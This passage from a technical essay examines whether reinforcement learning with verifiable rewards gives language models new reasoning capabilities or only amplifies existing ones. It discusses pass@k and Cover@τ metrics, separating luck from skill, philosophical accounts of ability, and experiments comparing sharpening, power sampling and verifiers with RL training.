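The re-test also changed the verifier. The base model often wrote answers in formats that Reasoning Gym's checkers rejected, while ProRL, which had trained on Reasoning Gym data, usually used the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats, such as fractions in mathematical typesetting code and digits without spaces between them. Some of the base model's failures in the original test may therefore have been formatting errors. A user whose software needs an exact format might still count them as failures, but they are weak evidence that the model could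 not solve the puzzles.

### Is every threshold arbitrary?

A critic can object that nothing important happens at any particular probability. With ε = 0.01, a rise from 0.009 to 0.011 counts as a new capability, but a rise from 0.011 to 0.99 does not. The two thresholds used by Wang and colleagues rule out the smaller rise, because p must increase at least fivefold to cross both. But they also exclude a rise from 0.03 to 0.99, because the task was not in the null set to begin with.

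Using two thresholds also creates a problem when training happens in stages. Suppose one stage raises p from 0.001 to 0.05, and another raises it from 0.05 to 0.9. Neither stage moves the task from the null set to the feasible set, although the two together do. A developer who compared the model before and after each stage would not record a new capability.

One reply is to make the threshold less arbitrary by deriving it from the number of attempts someone can make and the risk of failure they accept. Someone who can make k attempts and wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success needs p to be about 3/k when k is large, which is the rule of three in reverse. The threshold is about 0.003 for a thousand attempts and, calculated exactly, 0.31 for eight. The person also needs a way to recognize a success, since otherwise extra attempts may not help.

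But different users have different budgets. By this standard, a task with p = 0.001 is out of reach for someone who can afford a thousand attempts and within reach for someone who can afford ten thousand. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the first person can do the task too, although the model hasn't changed. We can therefore use a budget to decide whether training gave a particular user something new, but not whether the model has a new capability in general.

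Wang and colleagues use two thresholds. They take 0.125 from a budget that a user might have, and 0.023 from the number of attempts in their own experiment.

Another reply is to report results at every threshold. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.5, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. As τ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ falls from 100% to 0%, while the second's stays at 50%.

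The Cover@τ curve contains all the information in pass@k. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. When k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight moves toward small values of τ, with 95 percent of it below about 3/k, or 0.012 when k = 256. A high pass@256 can therefore come almost entirely from problems that the model seldom solves.

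Dragoi and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On unfamiliar probability problems, the untrained model did well at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had fallen sharply by 0.025. Across five sets of mathematics tasks, it solved an average of 14.9 percent of problems at least 20 percent of the time, and 1.1 percent at least 80 percent of the time. Training with GRPO raised the first figure to 22.7 percent and the second, by a larger margin, to 12.0 percent.

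Reporting the whole curve prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold that favors one side, but it doesn't show which problems changed. Two models can have identical curves and solve different problems. On one language benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model didn't, and how the base model's chances of success vary across problems. If one model leads at low thresholds and the other at high ones, a reader who wants a single verdict still has to decide which thresholds matter.

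The remaining reply is to treat newness as a matter of degree. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of repeated sampling, uses the term "success rate" instead of "coverage" because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solved or not. On this view, a rise from 0.009 to 0.011 is a small change and a rise from 0.011 to 0.99 is a large one, as most people would expect.

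A researcher could measure the change by how many times greater the odds of success become. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by about 9,000. This measure also solves the problem of stages, because multiplying the factors for each stage gives the factor for the whole change. Going from 0.001 to 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 53, and going from 0.05 to 0.9 multiplies them by 171, which together make about 9,000.

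But the odds scale also gives strange results. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a million multiplies the odds by about a million, but almost no user would notice it. Subtracting the probabilities instead makes that change negligible, but it treats a rise from 0.000001 to 0.5 as almost the same size as a rise from 0.5 to 1. Treating newness as a matter of degree removes the sharp boundary, but the researcher still has to choose a scale.

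It also requires an estimate of p before training, which is hard to get when successes are rare. If a base model fails all of 8,192 attempts and training then raises p to 0.9, we can be 95 percent confident that the odds rose at least 24,000-fold. In the running example the true factor is 9 million, and confirming it would take millions of attempts by the base model.

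## Whether one success in a thousand shows an ability or a lucky hit

Knowing a model's exact success probability p does not tell researchers how it reaches its correct answers. Suppose two systems enter a mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first picks a number at random. The second tries to solve the problem, reasons correctly in one attempt out of 1,000, and makes a mistake in the rest, with every wrong answer equally likely. Both have p = 0.001 on every problem and give every number equally often, so nobody could tell them apart from their final answers.

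Answers in the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser has a one in a thousand chance of being right on each attempt. With 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of solving a given problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in AIME24, not far short of the 23 that Yue and colleagues counted for their 7-billion-parameter base model. With 8,192, the largest budget that Wu and colleagues used on mathematics questions, it would have a 99.97 percent chance of solving each problem and a 99 percent chance of solving all 30.

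When a base model catches up with a trained one on AIME after a thousand attempts, some of its late successes may be luck. The base model can even overtake the trained one when training has removed no ability. Suppose neither model can solve a problem, but the base model's guesses vary while the trained model always gives the same wrong number. Only the base model will eventually guess the right answer.

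Real models do not guess uniformly, so these figures are not estimates of how many successes are lucky. If a guesser used only 100 of the 1,000 numbers, and the correct answers were spread evenly over all 1,000, its average p would still be 0.001, but it could never pass more than 10 percent of the problems. Partial knowledge makes lucky successes more common. A model that works out only that the answer is a multiple of 50 has 20 candidates left, and guessing among them succeeds within 128 attempts 99.9 percent of the time.

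### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a metric that excludes lucky answers. It counts an attempt as a success only if the model's answer is correct and so is its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering.

Let c be the probability that the reasoning is sound, α the chance of a correct answer when it is, and β the chance of a correct answer when it is not. Then

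p = cα + (1 − c)β

For the guesser, c is 0 and β is 0.001. For the reasoner, c is 0.001, α is 1 and β is 0. Pass@k depends on the whole sum, while CoT-Pass@K depends only on cα. The guesser therefore scores zero on CoT-Pass@K at every k, and the reasoner scores the same as it does on Pass@k.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later revised the paper under the same title. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model that other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. Reading every solution by hand was impractical, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They prompted it to look for missing steps and mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, even when the final answer was right. The judge assessed each solution three times, and they plotted the results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority or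 all three.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as in the tests by Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, possibly because those problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorized their solutions.

One rejected solution shows what the judge was looking for. The problem was to find the largest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every rhombus with its corners on a given hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. A correct calculation for that square gives 960, but the model also misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer. The model reached it by accident, but this was hardly a uniform guess among possible answers, because the model had used the equation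 of the hyperbola.

The stricter metric made less difference on other tests. On MATH500 and AMC23, the base model could already solve the problems correctly with enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the test and the training problems. They also compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the distilled model it was trained from and found no clear gap at large k on either AIME set, even on CoT-Pass@K.

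In programming, the verifier runs the code, so a model is much less likely to pass by guessing. Wen and colleagues therefore kept ordinary pass@k for these tasks. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. But Yue and colleagues, using other pairs of models, saw base models overtake trained ones in programming too, and guessing numerical answers cannot explain those results. Wen and colleagues called pass@k itself a flawed measure of reasoning in the 2025 version of their paper, but in the revision they limit the criticism to mathematics, especially hard problems with simple answers.

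### How far to trust the judge

Wen and colleagues say that using a model as the judge is a key limitation. If the judge wrongly approved one lucky solution in ten, the guesser's success rate on CoT-Pass@K would be 0.0001 instead of zero, and the guesser would appear to solve about 10 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Requiring three approvals would cut that to 0.1 percent if the judge's errors were independent. They probably are not, because the same model reads the same text each time and is likely to miss the same mistake again.

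The judge can also reject sound solutions, because its instructions treat missing steps as errors. This could penalize a model that reasons correctly but explains little. Such rejections matter most when the base model has only one or two sound solutions to a problem, since without them the problem no longer counts as solved. Wen and colleagues checked for this by reading cases in which the base model had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's objections. In their small hand check, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning in most of the base model's rare AIME24 successes.

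A separate experiment suggests that training changes more than whether solutions are sound. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base model on solutions written at different stages of reinforcement learning. Solutions from later stages generally produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in them, so a flawed solution can evidently still contain reasoning worth learning.

The group also offers an explanation of how training that rewards only answers can improve reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group. In a large group, the average scores are

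sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, α exceeds β, and the update favors sound reasoning on average. The guesser has no sound attempts to favor, so an update can only make the lucky number more likely.

This result describes the direction of an update and does not guarantee that the improvement carries over to new problems. It also does not hold if a model's mistaken beliefs lead to correct answers more often than sound reasoning does. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 400 steps the model almost always answered many of the training questions correctly, but on the median such question the judge approved the reasoning behind only about 70 percent of the correct answers. Once every answer in a group is correct,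 all the scores are zero, so training can no longer correct the reasoning. The reasoning therefore needs to be checked after training as well as before, even when the success rate is high.

### A network and the algorithm it has learned

Another argument for amplification rests on the distinction between a neural network and the algorithm it has learned. Suppose a network has learned to act as a calculator. Given "2 + 2 =", it still assigns the word "duck" a tiny probability. But the learned algorithm is arithmetic, which never yields "duck". If the software samples that word, the output is a malfunction, not something the calculator can do.

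The same reasoning applies to a language model forced, token by token, to write a proof from the year 3000. The network can produce the text, but its internal activity would not correspond to any reasoning its algorithm could carry out. As the number of samples k grows, sampling moves from unlikely results of the algorithm to accidents that have little to do with it. On this view, pretraining creates capabilities by shaping the algorithm, and reinforcement learning selects the best of what that algorithm can produce.

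One reply is that crossing pass@k curves are not evidence for this view of the mechanism, because a base model may do better at large k just because its answers are more varied. Repeated training could also take a model beyond its original algorithm. Each update strengthens computations that earned a reward, and the changed model then makes attempts that were less likely before. If some of those succeed, the next update strengthens the computations behind them too. Over many rounds, the model could move from outputs its original algorithm was likely to represent toward ones the network could once have produced only by accident.

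The calculator example also needs correcting, because a network computes the probabilities of all tokens before the software draws one. It therefore does the same calculation whether the software draws "4" or "duck". Any breakdown would come afterward, when the network has to continue text that its algorithm would not normally produce.

### Observations that would separate skill from luck

A simple test is to make the answers harder to guess. If the contest used numbers from 0 to 999,999 without making the reasoning harder, the guesser's success rate would fall to one in a million, while the reasoner's would stay at one in a thousand.

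| Attempts per problem | Guesser, 1,000 possible answers | Guesser, 1,000,000 possible answers | Reasoner, either contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 12% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 0.8% | 99.97% |

In the running example, researchers could run the passing program on new tests. A program that passed the original tests by accident would probably fail some of the new ones.

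Another test is to cut a successful solution off after each step and have the base model finish it many times from there. If the model reasoned its way to the answer, its success rate should rise once the text includes the crucial idea, whereas if it guessed, the rate would stay near 0.001 until the answer itself appeared. The results also bear on the argument about algorithms, because a base model that can continue from a rare step probably reached it as an unlikely move within its algorithm, while one that can't may have produced the step by accident.

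Researchers could investigate whether training has gone beyond the original algorithm by asking the base model to finish solutions that the trained model began. Success would suggest that training had mainly made a good start more likely. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the base model might fail through many small errors that reweighting could fix. A model that makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps completes a 200-step solution only 13 percent of the time. If the base model failed, researchers would have to compare the two models' internal computations, because outputs alone could not show whether the algorithm had changed.

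### Luck and control in philosophical accounts of ability

A standard example in philosophy, which goes back to *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (Kenny, 1976), is a poor darts player who hits the bullseye by luck. The throw proves that a hit was possible, but most people would deny that the player is able to hit the bullseye. Ability therefore seems to require more than possibility. On this view, one passing program in a million attempts does not by itself show that the base model is able to write such a program.

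People's judgments also depend on when they make them. Boylan notes in *Abilities and Success* that once someone has surfed a wave, it is hard to deny that they were able to surf it. Before the attempt, "I can surf that wave" is a stronger claim, because it implies that success is within the speaker's control. Similarly, someone looking at the one passing program may say that the base model was able to write it, while someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next program may say that the model can't write it. This may be part of why both amplification and creation seem plausible.

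The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related distinction, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, between simple and intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. The base model in the running example has at least the simple ability. The entry uses "ability" only for agents, so a reader who does not regard a language model as an agent could instead say that the model has a disposition, as glass has the disposition to break.

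On the best-known account, the conditional analysis, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The base model in the running example would almost certainly fail if it tried, so it lacks the ability. But a good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably had the ability to make it. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, avoids this problem by requiring success in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. The golfer qualifies despite the miss, and so does a trained model that fails one time in ten. By almost any standard of "sufficient", a model whose success rate rises from one in a million to nine in ten gains an ability.

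The success rate alone does not separate the guesser from the reasoner, because both succeed equally often. Wang and colleagues say that their threshold of 0.125 for feasible tasks distinguishes stable capability from "lucky guesses". But a guesser gets 25 percent of four-option multiple-choice questions right, twice that threshold. In the contest with 1,000 possible answers, the same threshold excludes both the guesser and the reasoner.

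Comparing performance with chance helps distinguish an ability from a lucky hit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as requiring average performance that stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes to the questions and prompts. If the baseline is random guessing, the guesser never qualifies, however few the possible answers. The reasoner doesn't qualify in the first contest, where it scores exactly at chance, but it does a thousand times better than chance in the contest with a million answers. In the running example, almost no random text is a working program, so even one success in a million is far above chance. The base model must have learned something relevant, although a lucky final step could still turn a program that almost works into one that passes.

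Kikkert's *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* separates two things that p combines. Local control distinguishes exercising an ability from succeeding by luck, and global availability means being able to perform the act in a variety of circumstances. The reasoner has control when it finds the right approach, but that approach is seldom available to it. The guesser never has control. If the base model's passing program came from sound reasoning, training mainly made an existing kind of success more available. If it came from luck, training that produced sound reasoning would also have added control.

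The conditional analysis can also be adapted to language models. In this version, a model has a capability if there are conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the problem changes in a relevant way and stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model is told to reply "12" to everything, its correct answer to 5 + 7 does not show that it can add, because it would also reply "12" to 5 + 8. The guesser fails this test too, since its answers do not depend on the problem.

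This account also allows for a third kind of system with p = 0.001, one that attempts the problem only once in 1,000 runs but always solves it when it does. A pretrained model might behave this way if it usually continued the question with unrelated text. Such a system has the capability even though its p is no higher than the guesser's. An evaluator could define "attempt" so narrowly that only successes count as attempts, so the definition has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

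In the running example, the adapted analysis makes the choice of prompt important. If a prompt that contained no part of the solution raised the base model's success rate from one in a million to nine in ten, the model would already have had the capability, and training would only have made it easier to use. Failing to find such a prompt would be some evidence that training created the capability, but not proof, because researchers could never try every prompt.

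## Training as search carried out in advance

Researchers can look for a better prompt, or they can keep the prompt and search the base model's outputs by drawing many attempts, scoring them and keeping the best. Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search during training, and afterward the model succeeds without repeating it. This is amortized search, in which computation done once during training serves every later use.

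The idea is older than language models. Thomas Anthony and colleagues tested a method called expert iteration on the board game Hex in 2017. A neural network suggests moves, a slower search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned in much the same way by playing against itself.

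AlphaZero's search had an outside check because the rules of a game determine who won. Some searches with language models have no such check and rank answers by a score from the model itself. Discussions of RLVR often treat these two kinds of search as the same, although they can push a model in opposite directions.

### Sharpening by the model's own score

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model could improve without outside feedback. A model cannot gain new information about the world by training on its own outputs. But it may be better at scoring answers than at writing them, and training can make the high-scoring answers easier to produce.

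A self-reward is any score for an answer that depends only on the base model. The simplest is the logarithm of the answer's probability:

r_self(y | x) = log P₀(y | x)

Other self-rewards divide this by the answer's length, measure how often the model reaches the same final answer, or use the grade the model gives its own answer when prompted. Sharpening shifts probability toward answers with a high self-reward. A fully sharpened model gives only the highest-scoring answer.

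Scoring one answer takes little computation, but finding the best one is hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast method that always worked would also give a fast way to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. After A, three endings are equally likely, and after B, the ending is always the same. Greedy decoding begins with A and produces an answer that has a probability of 20 percent, while the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40 percent.

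Once an answer's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always finds it, because no competing token can be more likely at any step. Training therefore only has to raise the best answer's probability above one half. Huang and colleagues study two ways to do this. The first draws N answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest self-reward. The second uses reinforcement learning, with the self-reward in place of a verifier. Substituting r_self for R in the earlier formula for the optimum, P₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, gives a distribution proportional to P₀(y)^(1 + 1/β), so a weaker penalty produces a sharper distribution.

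How much sampling this takes depends on how often the base model already produces its best answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / P₀(y* | x)

For each prompt, 1 / P₀(y* | x) is the expected number of attempts needed to draw y*. A few prompts on which y* is very unlikely can dominate the average, C. If y* has a probability of 0.1 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000.

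Suppose a method can only sample answers and read their probabilities, and draws the same number of answers for every prompt. The group proves that, for some classes of models, any such method needs at least about C × log|Π| / ε² samples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. |Π| is the number of candidate models, and ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Doubling C doubles this minimum, and halving ε quadruples it. Fine-tuning on the best of N answers comes close to the minimum. A variant that adjusts the number of answers to each prompt can beat it, because halving ε only doubles the samples the variant needs. Reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus can avoid the dependence on C, but only when the models have enough structure that some answers' scores give information about others.

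These theorems concern the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. When answers are long, even the most likely one may have a tiny probability, so Huang and colleagues also prove versions for answers that are nearly as likely.

In experiments, drawing 50 answers per prompt and keeping the most likely one beat ordinary sampling for all seven general-purpose models on six sets of questions, though it did not always beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. Relative to greedy decoding, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19 percent on MATH and by 2 percent on GSM8K. These figures are from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may overstate the method's benefit. In some other cases, accuracy fell as more answers were drawn per prompt, partly because the most likely answers were short and left out useful reasoning.

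### What a verifier adds

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, put both kinds of reweighting into one formula:

π*(y) ∝ P₀(y)^α exp(R(y)/β)

The exponent α sets how much weight the model's own likelihood gets, and R(y) is the verifier's reward, which gets more weight when β is small. With α = 1, the formula gives the RLVR optimum described earlier. Without the reward, it only sharpens the model's own distribution.

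Suppose exactly one program passes the tests and the base model writes it once in a million attempts. Sharpening could make it common or almost eliminate it, depending on how the failing attempts are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a trillion different programs, the passing program is a million times more likely than any one of them. With α = 2, its probability rises to one half, and with α = 4, it is nearly certain. But if a single wrong program has a probability of one in a thousand, then α = 4 makes the passing program a trillion times less likely than the wrong one.

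A verifier's reward multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor in both cases, because it depends on correctness and not on likelihood. The amount of information this takes has a simple formula. Keeping only the passing answers changes each one's probability from P₀(y) to P₀(y)/p. The KL divergence from the base distribution, measured in bits, is therefore

log₂(1/p)

For odds of one in a million, this is about 20 bits. Checking a single attempt provides far less, about 0.00002 bits on average, because the attempt is almost certain to fail. A million checks together provide about 21 bits.

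If the passing program is also the one the model scores highest, the model already contained those 20 bits. Otherwise, they have to come from outside the model. An answer key supplies facts that the model may not have. Unit tests and proof checkers apply rules that a model might be able to apply itself, so they may supply the results of computation the model did not do. Researchers can test how much of this outside help RLVR needs by measuring how much of RLVR's gain they can reproduce with sharpening alone.

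### Sharpening without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from a sharpened version of a base model's output distribution without changing the model's weights. Their target was the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. They used α = 4 for the reasoning tasks.

Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it applies the power to one token at a time, rather than to the complete answer. In the example with A and B, a temperature of 1/4 reduces the chance of beginning with B from 40 to 16 percent, because A is the more likely first token. The power distribution raises that chance to 84 percent, because the most likely complete answer begins with B.

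Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The model writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the two versions are. It does this ten times per block. For an answer of average length on MATH500, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

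The comparison was with models trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
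| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86 percent of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models, and lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models. But the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, and GRPO had barely helped Phi-3.5-mini even on mathematics, so these comparisons are weak tests of what reinforcement learning can do.

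### Results on harder problems

Mittal and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning framework to compare sharpening, which rewarded answers for their likelihood under the base model, with a task reward, which rewarded correct answers. They also tested power sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. For training on likelihood, it includes the final checkpoint and an earlier, better one.

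| Model and benchmark | Base | Power sampling, α = 4 | Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | Likelihood reward, final | Task reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
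| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

All three models were instruction-tuned. On MATH-500, power sampling came close to the task reward for Qwen2.5-3B, which supports Karan and Du. On the three harder competitions, it did worse than ordinary sampling.

Training on likelihood collapsed because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so the most likely answers are often very short. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the answer length during training, the final Llama model scored 44.5 percent on MATH-500 instead of 1.9 percent. In the original runs, the likelihood reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the optimizer was working as intended, but the target was bad. They conclude that sharpening at the time of use helps mainly because limited computation stops it from reaching its optimum.

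Two details in their results are more favorable to sharpening. Power sampling with α = 1 should reproduce the base model, but it scored 22.4 percent on AIME 2024 against the base model's 29.5, and 16.0 against 27.6 on AIME 2025. The implementation may therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat. Gentle sharpening through training, with α = 1.25 and no task reward, remained stable on the hard problems. It raised the score on HMMT 2025 from the base model's 9.4 percent to 15.3, close to the 16.6 reached with the task reward. On AIME 2025, though, it gained less than one point.

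In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between sharpening and reinforcement learning. They trained three base models with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared each trained model with power sampling from its base model. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 percent of the gain from GRPO for Qwen3-4B, 19 percent for Qwen3-8B and 27 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

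Part of the difference from Karan and Du's 86 percent comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured gains over sampling at temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the output distribution somewhat. If Karan and Du's gains are measured over their own low-temperature results, power sampling recovered 61 and 70 percent of the GRPO gain for the two Qwen models. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models and the training, including the set of problems and the limits on answer length.

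On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave the two Qwen models no consistent gain. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 problems from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, about the same as greedy decoding. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 problems from 20.0 to 16.7 percent. It also produced more answers that ended in repetition (13.1 percent compared with 6.7 percent) and more with no final answer. The way the method handles long texts may therefore explain some of the failure, and a better sampler might recover more.

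### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the parts of an answer where reinforcement learning makes the difference. At each step, they compared the base and trained models' most likely next tokens given the same text so far. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token; otherwise, they inserted the trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, these insertions made up about 4 percent of the tokens.

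| Method, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base | Solved in one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices that seem to have depended on context, since simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" made the base model worse. On MATH-500, borrowing the trained model's tokens recovered 86 to 107 percent of the gain across the three pairs of models.

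The base model still wrote 96 percent of the text, so an advocate of the amplification reading can argue that it could evidently carry out a solution once something steered it. But a typical answer had more than 6,000 tokens, so the trained model intervened about 250 times, and each intervention changed the text from which the base model continued. The experiment shows that the useful changes are sparse, but they did not come from the base model's own likelihoods.

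### Agreement as a self-reward

Self-rewards other than likelihood may recover more. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among many attempts, needs no verifier. Huang and colleagues treat it as a form of sharpening and found that it generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most likely answer did.

Zhang and colleagues' yearly results imply that a vote among 16 base-model attempts answered 20 of the 120 AIME problems correctly, or 16.7 percent. That closes about 70 percent of the gap between the base model's single-attempt score and the trained model's. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, voting raised the untrained Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 to 66.3 percent, almost equal to the trained model's single-attempt score of 66.9 percent. On these benchmarks, the base model's outputs contain more information about the right answer than their likelihoods suggest.

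Voting helped the trained models as well. With 16 votes each, the trained Qwen3-4B answered 31 of the 120 AIME problems correctly and the base model answered 20. Voting also cannot pick out a rare solution. In the running example, a million attempts would produce about one passing program, which would lose to any mistake the model made twice. Sharpening by agreement can explain gains on problems where the right answer is already the most common one, but not a rise in the success rate from one in a million to nine in ten when some wrong answer is more common.

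### Does success with search already count as a capability?

These results bear on a deflationary argument, which concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model no new capability:

1. Given enough attempts and a verifier, search over the base model finds whatever the trained model outputs.
2. What a model can do with search is already its capability.
3. Therefore, training adds no capability.

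The first premise holds for a softmax model with unlimited attempts. How much it matters in practice depends on how much compute the search takes. The main problem with the premise is that training can improve a model on tasks for which nobody ran a search. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion also requires the second.

The program that guesses encryption keys at random is a counterexample to the second premise. With unlimited guesses and a way to test each one, it would eventually find the key, but picking out the correct guess would depend entirely on the test.

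The base model contributes far more than the key-guessing program does. If only one 200-token program passes, singling it out from random text with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens takes about 2,970 bits. Singling it out from the base model's attempts takes only 20, so more than 99 percent of the information in the program comes from the base model. This is a good reason to give pretraining most of the credit, but the number of bits is a poor guide to whether the model can do the task. Every missing bit doubles the expected search. The model cannot reliably deliver the passing program without the tests, and the tests cannot write programs, so reliable success depends on both.

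In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) left the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged and trained a separate verifier to score its partial solutions. The verifier learned from sampled solutions marked as correct or incorrect. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts, the system solved 74.6 percent of MATH-500, about the same as the 74.7 percent solved by models whose own weights had been fine-tuned.

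The base model's success rate depended on which verifier chose among its solutions. For the hardest problems, the group selected those that a model trained with reinforcement learning had failed in all 16 attempts. On these, choosing at random succeeded 2.7 percent of the time, conventional trained verifiers scored as low as 1.7 percent, and the group's own verifier scored 6.9 percent. A deflationist could say that the base model must have had the capability all along, since its weights never changed. But "what a model can do with search" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what guides the search.

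The second premise is more plausible when the model guides its own search. A mathematician who tries a hundred approaches on paper and recognizes the one that works can solve the problem, because the same person does the trying and the checking. By the same standard, we can fairly credit a base model with whatever it achieves through power sampling or majority voting. Karan and Du interpret their own results this way, describing base models as more capable than ordinary sampling shows.

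But the conclusion follows only if both premises cover the same kind of search. If the second covers only search that the model guides itself, the first must mean that a base model can find whatever the trained model outputs by using only its own scores. The experiments support this claim for a large part of the gain on easier mathematics problems and for a smaller part, or none, on harder ones. In the running example, the claim is false if the base model scores some wrong program above the one that passes.

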